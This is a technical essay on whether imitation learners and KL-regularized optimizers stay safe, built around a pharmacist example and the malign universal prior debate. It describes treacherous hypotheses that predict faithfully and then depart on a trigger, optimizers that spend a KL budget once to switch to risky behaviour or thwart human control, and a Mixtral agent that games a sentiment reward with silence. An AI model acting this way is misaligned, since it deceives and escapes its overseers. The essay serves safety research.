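Let P and Q be probability distributions over infinite sequences, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This means Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states that if Q generates the data and both distributions are updated on it, then with probability one their conditional distributions over the entire future merge in total variation. That is, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event tends to zero.

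Let Q describe the pharmacist acting in the real environment and P describe the imitator acting in the same environment. By dominance, every event is at least w(τ) times as likely under P as under Q, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. If the imitator takes over after the pharmacist has produced a trusted history of k actions, and k is large enough, any event is about as likely as it would have been if the pharmacist had continued. Neither the environment nor the bad event has to be computable.

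The risk can vanish while a dangerous hypothesis keeps 29% of the weight, because the hypothesis only matters if the signal appears. If the signal has a fixed chance of appearing each day, it will eventually appear during the trusted history, and the pharmacist's next relevant action will rule the hypothesis out. If the signal can never appear, the hypothesis keeps its weight and does no harm. In other environments, the signal might never appear because its chance shrinks from day to day. The probability that it will appear later then tends to zero as the history without it gets longer.

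The theorem therefore covers only histories that the pharmacist produces, in the environment where the pharmacist worked. If someone moves the imitator to a pharmacy where the signal is common, its risk at the signal is still 29%.

Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves this by contradiction. If the condition fails, there are events whose probability tends to zero under P but stays above some fixed positive number under Q. If the two distributions merged anyway, then after some finite time P would give these events nearly the same conditional probabilities as Q does, following nearly all of the histories that Q might have produced by that time. There are only finitely many such histories, and each has a positive probability under P, so the events' overall probability under P could not tend to zero. For an imitator, realizability can therefore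 be relaxed only a little. The trusted policy does not have to be one of the hypotheses, but the mixture must not rule out anything that the policy might do, even over an infinite future.

*Weak merging*, which concerns events within a finite horizon, is enough for some purposes. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies this form of merging.

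The theorem assumes probabilities that sum to one, but the universal mixture's can sum to less because it includes programs that never finish. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, describe the usual solution, adding a symbol for "no further output". This preserves dominance, and therefore absolute continuity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also extends the theorem to semi-distributions. Producing no action then becomes one more outcome, and its probability tends to zero if the pharmacist always acts. Meanwhile, an imitator might stop working mid-shift, so the designers must decide whether that counts as a bad event.

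### How long the trusted history has to be

The merging theorem gives no rate of convergence, and under a universal prior no computable rate exists for statements about the whole future. Leike and Hutter show this for the statement that all ravens are black. If every raven is black, the statement's probability under the universal prior tends to one, but after t observations it still falls short of one by at least a constant times 2^(−m(t)). The function m(t) is the complexity of the simplest whole number that is t or larger, and it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

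The same thing happens with our pharmacist. The program for the hypothesis "phones until step n, then fills without phoning" is longer than the true policy's by about K(n) bits, the length needed to specify n. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten, have very short descriptions. With n that large, a million phone calls don't lower the hypothesis's weight relative to the true policy's.

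No computable rate exists. Suppose a program could take any number b and output a step T(b) by which the doubt was sure to be below 2^(−b). That program and b would together specify T(b) in about 2 · log₂ b bits plus a constant, so the hypothesis that the pharmacist changes immediately after step T(b) would still have a weight of at least a constant times 1/b². For large b, this is far more than 2^(−b), so the program cannot exist. Designers therefore have no general method for computing how many trusted actions they need before the imitator's chance of *ever* causing harm is below a level they choose.

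The near future is easier. Ebtekar and Cohen note that confidence about the next few steps typically becomes high much earlier, and the limit on total error lets us put numbers on this. Suppose the pharmacist never causes the bad event. We choose one of the first N steps at random, let the imitator take over there for m steps, and then return control to the pharmacist. The KL divergence at any one step counts towards at most m of the possible takeovers. The average probability that the imitator causes the bad event while it is in control is therefore at most

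m · ln(1/w(τ)) / N

If w(τ) = 0.5 and each takeover lasts ten steps, choosing a takeover from the first thousand steps brings the average risk below 0.7%. For the million-bit pharmacist, getting the same bound requires choosing from the first billion steps. The bound also grows in proportion to the takeover length m, so it gives no guarantee for an imitator that keeps control indefinitely.

Even for short takeovers, the risk at particular times can be much higher than the average. In the signal example, a takeover in an ordinary week has almost no risk, while one that begins just as the signal first appears has a risk of more than a quarter.

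## Hypotheses that fit the trusted history and then depart from it

The pharmacist example includes one hypothesis, C, that acts safely until the signal appears and riskily from then on. A universal prior contains a hypothesis like C for every event a program can recognize and every behaviour a program can produce. Most of these hypotheses have very little weight, but a longer record of ordinary work does not reduce that weight.

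### Copying a policy until something new happens

Take any hypothesis ν, any event E that has not happened yet, and any computable behaviour g. We can build a new hypothesis, ν′, that copies ν until E happens and follows g from then on:

ν′(a | h) = ν(a | h) if E has not happened in h

ν′(a | h) = g(a | h) if it has

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this construction for one particular g, a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, but it works for any g. To write a program for ν′, we need the program for ν, a test for E, a program for g and a few lines to join them. If the joining takes d bits, the program for ν′ is longer than the one for ν by at most

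Δ = K(E) + K(g) + d

bits, so ν′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν. Until E happens, the two hypotheses give every action the same probability, so the ratio between their weights stays where it started, as it did for A and C.

Suppose E is the arrival of the year 2040 and g is filling every prescription without phoning. If the test for E takes 11 bits, g takes 6 and joining them takes 3, then ν′ is 20 bits longer than ν and has 2⁻²⁰ of its weight, or about one millionth. The ratio is still the same on the last day of 2039, after perhaps a million phone calls.

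Every hypothesis in the mixture has a counterpart like this, so when E happens the counterparts together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For any sequence of actions after E,

ξ(later actions | h) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · g(later actions | h)

In the example, the imitator has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of filling every prescription without phoning from the start of 2040 on, whatever the pharmacist did before then and however long the record is.

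A one-in-a-million chance hardly matters for ordinary mistakes, but it is a thousandfold increase for a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the pharmacist. The chances also add up, so if a thousand events of similar complexity happen while the imitator is in charge, its chance of switching to g at one of them is about one in a thousand. Δ is only an upper limit on the number of bits the switch adds. If the program for ν already contains a calendar, a test for the year 2040 might take just a few more bits.

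But g can be anything, and many of the simple departures are harmless, such as a new way of greeting the doctor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues themselves consider simple inhuman behaviour fairly unlikely when an imitator just samples its actions, though this does not carry over to an optimizer that searches for such behaviour. Keeping these hypotheses in the mixture is also not a mistake, since even someone who had read the whole record could not be certain what the pharmacist would do in 2040.

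### What more trusted data can do

As the trusted history gets longer, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event still to come is more complex. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. Unfortunately, they also prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

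The proof uses events of the form "the record is now T steps long". Each happens exactly once and has complexity of about K(T), so the simplest one still to come at step t has complexity of about m(t), the slow-growing function from the result about black ravens. To see why m grows so slowly, take any computable function f that has whole-number values, never decreases and tends to infinity, and let b = f(t). A program can calculate f(1), f(2) and so on until it finds the first T at which f exceeds b. Since f never decreases, T must be larger than t. Specifying T requires f, which is fixed, and b, which takes about 2 · log₂ b bits, far less than b when b is large. So at step t, some event still to come has complexity far below f(t). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues take this step from a theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970.

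The simplest event still to come might be extremely far in the future, so we can conclude little from the theorem alone about a machine that will be in service for ten years. But simple events are common in the near future too. A record of a million actions will pass 2²⁰ after about 5% more actions, and a record of a trillion will pass 2⁴⁰ after about 10% more. In a standard code for whole numbers, the exponent 20 takes 9 bits and the exponent 40 takes 11. So a million times as much data makes the next power of two only two bits more complex, which reduces the relative weight of a hypothesis that switches there by a factor of four.

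A step count is an artificial trigger, but real surprises are common too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

None of this contradicts the theorem on merging of opinions, which gives no rate.

Designers can still collect more varied data. Since only a trusted action after the signal can rule out C, it would make sense to show the pharmacist the signal on purpose. Such drills are limited because people can only stage events they think of, and a hypothesis can always limit its departure to signals that nobody announced as drills. But each extra condition takes more bits to write, so a wide range of drills leaves only departures with more complicated triggers.

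### How simple a departure can be

The other part of the penalty is K(g), which is small for behaviours as simple as filling everything or doing nothing. In 2019, David Krueger argued that extremely capable behaviour might be simple too. Cohen and Hutter restate his argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* as follows. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". If an imitator found that some of the recorded actions fit the simpler description, it would pursue X in the best possible way in similar situations, which typically involves taking control of humanity and its resources to ensure X.

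Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for the whole record. A hypothesis in which people choose the actions in most situations and an optimal planner chooses them in a few would be strangely complicated. The data would also count against it in those few situations, because no person has ever acted optimally in a sense that includes taking over the world. They think the argument confuses two kinds of competence: careful, goal-directed work, which resembles what is in the record, and seizing every available resource, which does not. An imitator clever enough to plan a takeover should be able to distinguish the two.

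This seems convincing for situations like those in the record. In new situations, "cumbersome" means Δ extra bits, and the 2024 theorem, which Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote, implies that optimal planning for a simple goal may need few of them. The two positions are compatible. If Δ is 50, this construction gives an imitator that samples its actions about one chance in 10¹⁵ of following the planner, a risk most people would accept, but an optimizer would have a reason to seek out that hypothesis.

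### When a machine takes over the record

When an imitator starts work, a machine is choosing the actions for the first time. If anything in the history reveals this, such as a login name or a customer's remark, a hypothesis can test for it with little added complexity. Unlike a switch in the year 2040, this one is plausible in its own right, because it is true that a person made the earlier entries and software makes them from now on. The hypothesis then has to predict what the software will do, and nothing in the setup assumes that the software can be trusted.

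*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses this problem for language models. Suppose we ask a good predictive model for a research paper dated some years from now. The model may predict that an AI system will probably have written the paper, and so predict what that system would write rather than what a person would. A better understanding of the world would not help, because the prediction may well be correct. The designers asked the model to predict what the record would contain, when they wanted it to predict what a person would write.

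Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made a related point in the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen announced his imitation work with Hutter and Nanda. One proposal for making imitators more useful is to have them predict what people would produce if they could think about a problem for a very long time. Kosoy warned that an unaligned AI might influence the prediction, either from the future or from imagined scenarios in which somebody builds one. Predicting the work of many people thinking briefly in parallel would avoid this problem, but not every task can be divided that way.

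A milder case comes from Gwern Branwen's 2022 story. As Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument behind it, an imitator of human text infers that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, then continues the story, in which the AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing supports this inference unless someone deliberately starts such a story, since "people on Earth produced these actions" is both true and a better explanation. They add that even then, the imitator is predicting a human author. People can write about a character who takes over a fictional world, but they don't know how to take over the real one, so an accurate imitation of their writing would not contain a working plan. This second objection depends on the author being human, so it does not help when the predictor expects an actual machine to produce the next action.

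An imitator is itself the software whose actions it would be predicting. If it expects the software to fill prescriptions without phoning and acts on that expectation, the prediction comes true, and the same holds if it expects the software to phone. Knowing who is acting therefore gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

Labelling each action in the history with who chose it, as in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's scheme, helps with part of this. Designers can then ask what the pharmacist would do next, even though a machine will take the next action. A hypothesis could still use the label as its event E and predict that the pharmacist becomes careless once a machine has taken a turn. The original record cannot refute this prediction, but one action by the pharmacist after the machine's turn might.

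### Beings inside a hypothesis

The departures described so far are unintentional. In 2016, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that some hypotheses under a universal prior might depart from the data on purpose.

The argument starts with a very short program that can simulate a whole universe. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the example of the Game of Life, in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. In some simple universes, beings with preferences may evolve and gain control of more and more of their surroundings, because control is useful for almost any purpose. To serve as a hypothesis, the program must also specify which part of the universe to read as its output, such as one particular cell at regular intervals.

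Christiano suggested that such beings might work out that other civilizations use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. They could guess where in their universe a simple program would read its output, and make the output there look like the data that some important decision depends on. Most of these attempts would not match the actual data, but some might match by luck, and would gain weight as long as they kept predicting correctly. Then, at a well-chosen moment, the beings would make a false prediction. In Cohen and Hutter's version, they use the false prediction to get an AI built that serves their interests.

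The program contains neither E nor g from the construction above, because the beings work out both. The formula for Δ does not limit the description length of such a hypothesis, and E would be the moment when an error has the greatest effect.

An honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data come from. Christiano thought the second part was complex enough that a hypothesis like this could be shorter, and so have more weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 200 bits to pick out our record among all the places data might come from. The beings care only about records on which something important depends, and picking out ours among those might take just 120 bits. If specifying the beings, their plan and the place to read takes 50 extra bits, their hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the honest one and has about a billion times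 its weight. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the dispute is largely about what they might be.

Cohen and Hutter reply that, whatever distribution over important and exploitable worlds the beings use, another hypothesis samples from that distribution directly. It saves the same 80 bits and has no beings in it to make deliberate errors, and they claim it is much simpler. Beings wouldn't adopt the beings' scheme just because they are intelligent. They would also have to be untroubled by the resources it requires and by never being able to check whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too, and conclude that something like Descartes' demon had been feeding us our experiences.

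Cohen and Hutter also call Christiano's remark about room for improvement a mistake. They argue that specifying exactly where the data come from is as hard for the beings as for anyone else, because the beings have to choose that place too. They say Christiano seemed to accept this in an earlier exchange, but they have since struggled to get clarity about his view.

The reply seems right that involving the beings does not in itself shorten the description of a location. Any shortening has to come from the restriction to important worlds, which shortens the reply's direct hypothesis too. But the direct hypothesis has to define "important" in its program, including whatever that requires about decisions, predictors and civilizations. The rival program describes a simple universe whose inhabitants work out the definition. It isn't obvious which program is shorter, so the reply shows less than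 it first appears to.

Another objection comes up in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The beings would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it while using much less computing power than it takes to *use* the prior. One participant doubts that such a gap exists. Another replies that such gaps are very common, because there are nearly always several algorithms for the same problem that differ greatly in efficiency. That makes the gap plausible in general, but it doesn't show that one exists here.

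### The ratio of treacherous to true weight

The 2021 discussion turned to the total weight of the *treacherous* hypotheses, which predict well in order to err later, divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought the approach would fail if this ratio was too high.

To see why, consider what a long record does. Cohen described an early phase in which most of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth make mistakes and drop out quickly. After that, the main rivals are hypotheses that are capable of predicting the demonstrator and choose when not to. If the ratio of treacherous to true weight is r, and nothing else remains, the true policy's weight is

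w = 1 / (1 + r)

If r is one in a thousand, w is 0.999, and the event bound adds at most a tenth of a percent to the risk of any bad event. If r is 2¹⁰⁰, w is about 10⁻³⁰, and the event bound is useless. More data from the demonstrator would not change r, because a treacherous hypothesis loses no weight until it errs.

Christiano thought a ratio of that size was quite possible. If the programs are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he would be surprised if the shortest true and treacherous programs were closer in length than that. He added that if a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous programs must also be shorter, since one could pad the first with arbitrary bits. Catching one of them in an error might therefore leave many others. Cohen thought that an imitator that asks for help could handle this,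 with the number of requests growing at most in proportion to r, but if r is 2¹⁰⁰, that would be far too many requests.

Cohen's best guess was that the true program is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous program has to compute the right answer and also decide when and how to depart from it, so removing the second part should leave a simpler, honest predictor. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Extracting the beings' honest predictions would take extra bits to specify where in their universe to find them. Christiano saw this as the central issue. He also noted that if Cohen's argument worked, we could just use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data and would need no further solution. Cohen agreed, and said that he worked on the problem in case his argument was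 wrong.

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (May 2021), Abram Demski criticizes a similar argument he had encountered, that a hypothesis containing an agent must be more complex than a plain one because it needs a model of the world, among other things. He calls this exactly wrong, because nobody knows how to prove such a bound and the problem would disappear if they did. His criticism seems fair to apply to anyone who treats the claim as established, but Cohen offered it only as a best guess.

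Kosoy first argued that the ratio was either harmless or irrelevant, but later withdrew the argument. She had reasoned that if treacherous hypotheses do not make our laws of physics much easier to describe, the ratio should not be large. If they do, we are probably living in a hostile simulation ourselves and have worse problems than AI. Christiano objected that the simplest good predictor that runs on a real computer may well reason about which parts of reality are important, and that this would not be evidence that reality works that way. Kosoy later concluded that a treacherous hypothesis can save bits without simplifying the laws of physics at all, because it explains why the predictor is at a point so suitable for an attack. The saving is in the *bridge rules*, which connect a description of the universe to the particular data the predictor receives.

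She then proposed changing the prior so that shorter bridge rules would no longer be an advantage. To draw a hypothesis from the new prior, we take these steps:

1. Draw a program h from the universal prior.
2. Draw a whole number n with probability proportional to 1/n^(1+α), where α is close to zero, so that very large values are fairly common.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with n states. This is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of its n states it is in.
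4. Pass the output of h through the automaton.

The program h supplies the physics, which should be short but may take a long time to run. The automaton supplies the bridge rules, which may be long but should be easy to run. Kosoy's idea is that this prior already allows long bridge rules, so a treacherous hypothesis gains little by shortening them. She acknowledged that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor. But the problem also involves only a constant factor, so such a change could be enough to solve it.

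Christiano had tried something similar, but found a problem with giant universes that perform every possible computation. Their physics is trivial, and the bridge rules can pick out any computation. Kosoy answered that her bridge rules have to come from a random automaton, which is far less likely to contain a given set of instructions than a random program is, so a hypothesis gains nothing by moving everything into the automaton. That deals with the giant universes, but it raises a question about the proposal itself, since the honest hypothesis also has to get its bridge rules from a random automaton. Kosoy thought one could probably prove a theorem here, but she gave only a sketch.

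Christiano worried more broadly that a universal prior is predictably wrong in several ways, including its bridge rules and its choice of programming language. Unless designers get nearly everything right, beings who understand the prior better than they do may find a flaw to exploit. He preferred to aim for predictors that can notice whatever such beings would notice, including that some decisions matter much more than others. Kosoy was more optimistic, because not every flaw in a prior helps an attacker. If a prior favours a certain kind of universe, most of the beings in its hypotheses will have evolved in such universes. They will tend to share the bias and aim at similar universes, which are less likely to match ours. Such a flaw therefore lowers the weights of the treacherous hypotheses and the true one by about the same factor.

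The disagreement remains unresolved, since no one has proved that r is small or calculated that it is large. Limiting running time, for example by allowing only linear-time hypotheses as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest, would exclude programs that simulate entire universes. But it would also exclude an honest hypothesis that works by simulating physics, and a fast program might still contain a schemer.

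*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* argues that the problem extends beyond universal priors. In its example, a powerful predictor advises humans on whether to go to war with an alien species. The predictor considers who might be simulating it and concludes that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. It expects them to arrange their simulations so that advice favourable to the aliens turns out to be right, which affects its advice to the humans. Some hypotheses in a mixture over policies might reason this way about their own situation, although the mixture itself does not.

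Designers cannot rule out a treacherous hypothesis by experiment either. Even if they tested the imitator on a million of the pharmacist's actions that it had not seen, such a hypothesis would predict every one as well as the true policy does.

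## What happens when an optimizer is kept close to the imitator

An imitator performs about as well as the people it imitates. Designers who want better performance can give the machine a reward to maximize, but it may exploit the reward. A common compromise is to maximize reward while staying close to a *base policy*, whose behaviour the designers know better. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence KL(π‖base), where π is the optimizing policy. This direction of the divergence gives heavy weight to actions that the optimizer often takes and the base policy almost never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues sum the divergence over the optimizer's whole future, assuming the least favourable observations.

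Designers can set a hard limit on this total, or they can subtract a penalty from the reward and have the machine maximize

E[R] − β · KL(π‖base)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents the penalty as the usual protection against errors in a language model's learned reward. The best policy under the penalty has a simple form, derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

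π(y) ∝ base(y) · exp( R(y) / β )

Here y is a complete response. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Tomasz Korbak and two co-authors interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response that the base policy never gives stays at probability zero, but a very small probability can become large. Suppose one response has a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy and earns a reward of 1, while every other response earns 0. The best policy gives that response about 2% of the time with β = 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

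### When the base is the trusted policy itself

Imagine that designers could use τ as the base policy. Let q be the probability that the pharmacist causes a bad event B over some period, and p the probability that the optimizer does. Both work in the same environment, so only their actions can tell them apart. Someone who learns only whether B happened has, on average, no more evidence about who was acting than someone who sees the whole history. Therefore

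p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ KL(π‖τ)

On the left, the terms p · ln p and (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − q)) is never negative. That leaves

p ≤ ( KL(π‖τ) + ln 2 ) / ln(1/q)

With a limit of 10 nats and a q of one in a million, this is 10.69/13.82, or about 0.77. An event that the pharmacist would cause one time in a million could become more likely than not. Solving the first inequality exactly lowers the figure only to 0.76, which an optimizer rewarded solely for causing B would reach. Even a limit of one nat allows B a probability of almost 10%.

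A KL limit guarantees that a very bad outcome stays very unlikely only if the limit is far below ln(1/q), where q is the outcome's probability under the base policy. ln(1/q) is only 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion event. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues omit this condition, so their claim is too strong when they write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy.

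If q is zero, ln(1/q) is infinite, so p must also be zero, however large the limit. Staying close to τ therefore protects completely against anything the pharmacist would *never* do, but much less well against things the pharmacist would do very rarely.

### Replacing the trusted policy with its imitator

Nobody has τ as a program, so the base policy has to be an imitator. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the optimizer can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to τ, without the optimizer being close to τ.

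Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that KL(optimizer‖τ) can be infinite even when KL(optimizer‖base) and KL(τ‖base) are both small. In their example, τ is a coin that never lands heads, and the base policy and the optimizer are both coins that land heads 1% of the time. KL(optimizer‖base) is then zero and KL(τ‖base) is about 0.01, but KL(optimizer‖τ) is infinite. Replacing the 1% with a smaller positive probability brings KL(τ‖base) as close to zero as desired, while KL(optimizer‖τ) remains infinite.

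In the bound on p, q is now the imitator's probability of causing B. In the earlier example, hypotheses in which the pharmacist fills every prescription without phoning from 2040 onward held about a millionth of the weight. A 10-nat limit around the imitator allows the optimizer to do this with probability up to about 0.77, while the same limit around τ rules it out completely if the pharmacist would never do it.

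The signal example is worse because an optimizer can act riskily *forever* after the signal appears with a total KL divergence of at most 1.30 nats. This limit is ln(1/0.27), where 0.27 is the weight, after twenty phone calls, of hypothesis C, which turns risky when the signal appears. The first risky action accounts for 1.29 nats. It also raises C's weight to 0.98, so the base policy then assigns high probability to risky actions, and all the later ones together add less than 0.02 nats. After a hundred phone calls, the total would be 1.25 nats, because C's weight would be slightly higher.

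A penalty works no better than a limit here. The optimizer incurs the penalty essentially once but may keep receiving reward for acting riskily, so over a long enough future the reward outweighs the penalty at any fixed β.

All this depends on the base policy treating the optimizer's actions as evidence about the pharmacist. If it didn't update its weights on those actions, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator doesn't, each risky action would use up 1.29 nats, and a 10-nat limit would allow seven of them. A language model used as a base policy behaves more like one that treats the actions as evidence, since it conditions on the whole transcript, including what the optimizer wrote.

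### Little constraint in novel situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this for the universal prior. Let U be a utility function that scores histories of m steps between 0 and 1, and let E be an event that happens for the first time at step t. Take any value v below the best that the optimizer could expect from there, according to its own model of the world. Then some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

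KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ bits, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

where h is the history so far and d is a constant.

The proof uses the switching hypotheses described earlier, which here switch to a planner that achieves more than v. Once E happens, the mixture therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the planner gives it. The log ratio of the planner's probability to the mixture's is then at most Δ bits for every sequence, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of these log ratios.

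The upper bound in nats is Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69 · Δ. The paper's 2024 preprint divides Δ by log 2, although the proof requires multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the preprint's bound is still true but about twice as large as necessary.

A sampling imitator would make a departure with a Δ of 50 about once in 10¹⁵ times. An optimizer could make it every time with a KL divergence of only 35 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability. Tightening the limit on the divergence reduces the risk only roughly in proportion. With a limit of 3.5 nats, the optimizer could still follow the planner with a probability of 10% and otherwise imitate.

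For an agent that adds up its rewards, U has a very short program. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible plans, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The term K(v · ξ(h)) is harder to interpret. The planner's program searches for better and better policies and uses the number v · ξ(h) to determine when to stop. Since v can be any value below the best, one can choose a v that makes this number simple, though this may reduce utility.

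The bound does not depend directly on τ or on the number k of trusted actions. A longer record affects it indirectly, but only a little. In the earlier example, a million times as much data made the next new event two bits more complex, which adds 1.4 nats to the bound. More data can also make the stopping number harder to specify, but even if the record's probability were 2 to the power of minus one billion, fewer than about 60 bits should be enough to specify the stopping number to within 1%.

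The optimizer can also wait before departing from the base policy. The total KL divergence is the amount used before E plus the expected amount used afterwards, so a policy that imitates the base until something new happens still has its whole KL allowance left. A small limit per action can therefore add up to a large total. If Δ were 200 bits, or 139 nats, a machine that takes a million actions could make the switch under an average limit of 0.00014 nats per action.

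The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists close to the imitator, but not that this policy is dangerous. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that could get maximal reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. They think it fairly plausible that only strategies like this achieve near-maximal reward permanently. If that is wrong for some task, the theorem's policy may be harmless there. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how far the policy must depart from the imitator, and nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case.

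### Why total variation distance does worse

The KL divergence may be the wrong measure, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that limiting the total variation distance instead has a serious flaw, even if the base policy is τ itself. This distance, which the merging theorem uses, is the largest gap in any event's probability. An optimizer that maximizes utility within a total variation limit makes only optimal actions more probable than the base policy does.

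This is because moving one percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of total variation wherever it goes. The optimizer does best by moving it from the lowest-scoring behaviour to the highest-scoring, even if the pharmacist would never behave that way. Under a total variation limit of 0.01, an optimizer could cause a bad event 1% of the time even if the pharmacist never would. Any finite limit on KL(π‖τ) excludes that event altogether.

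The comparison is less one-sided for events that the pharmacist rarely causes. A total variation limit of 0.01 keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event at or below about 1%, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats allows it to reach 76%. But the total variation limit also means that expected utility can rise by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any such gain comes entirely from optimal behaviour, which the designers were worried about in the first place.

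### An experiment with Mixtral

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also looked for the effect in the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which predicts text and has had no reward training. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The unmodified Mixtral model wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens, the word-sized pieces that language models read and write.

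The experimenters first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they gave the agent a hard budget for each episode, which they raised gradually during training to a final 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

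The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from a silent student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many silent exchanges fit in a short transcript. When allowed to diverge from the base model by 20 nats, the agent used much of that allowance early on to establish the silence. The base model then gave more silence a high probability, so continuing it added very little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. When allowed only 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or make sure that every line was empty, but it used almost all of its allowance trying.

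Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the agent with more room to optimize won.

| Comparison | Wins on "better" | Wins on "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 v. base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget 10 v. base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget 20 v. budget 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experimenters then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the budget per token, empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues advise people who train language models to track the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

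They also argue that the agents strayed much further from real conversations than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Probably fewer than one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you," though this is a guess. If so, the agent's KL divergence from the source of the data is above 10 nats, even though its divergence from Mixtral is not.

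The results support the part of the theory in which an optimizer diverges from an imitator once, to redirect it to simple behaviour, and then continues with almost no further divergence. As the experimenters acknowledge, the results don't support the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple *because* it is near-optimal. Silence is simple whatever its reward, and it earned a high reward here because of a quirk in the reward function. The experiment also had no counterpart to the unprecedented event E. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture, though its training aims to make KL(data‖model) small, the same direction of KL divergence as for a Bayesian imitator.

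### Who still uses the penalty

In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers of all cutting-edge language models regularized them towards a purely predictive base policy. Since then, developers' practices have diverged depending on where the reward comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then train the language model to score well on it. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty as the most popular safeguard against over-optimization, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Some developers also use the penalty in other kinds of training. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a recipe for training models to review scientific papers, includes it with a weight of 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization".

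Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models on mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. In *Q&A 3* of his course on training language models, Lambert names Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and DAPO as 2025 recipes without the penalty, and DeepSeek-R1 as one that kept it. Developers tend to give practical reasons for dropping it. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of the developers' two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics.

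The penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents that use tools over many steps. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

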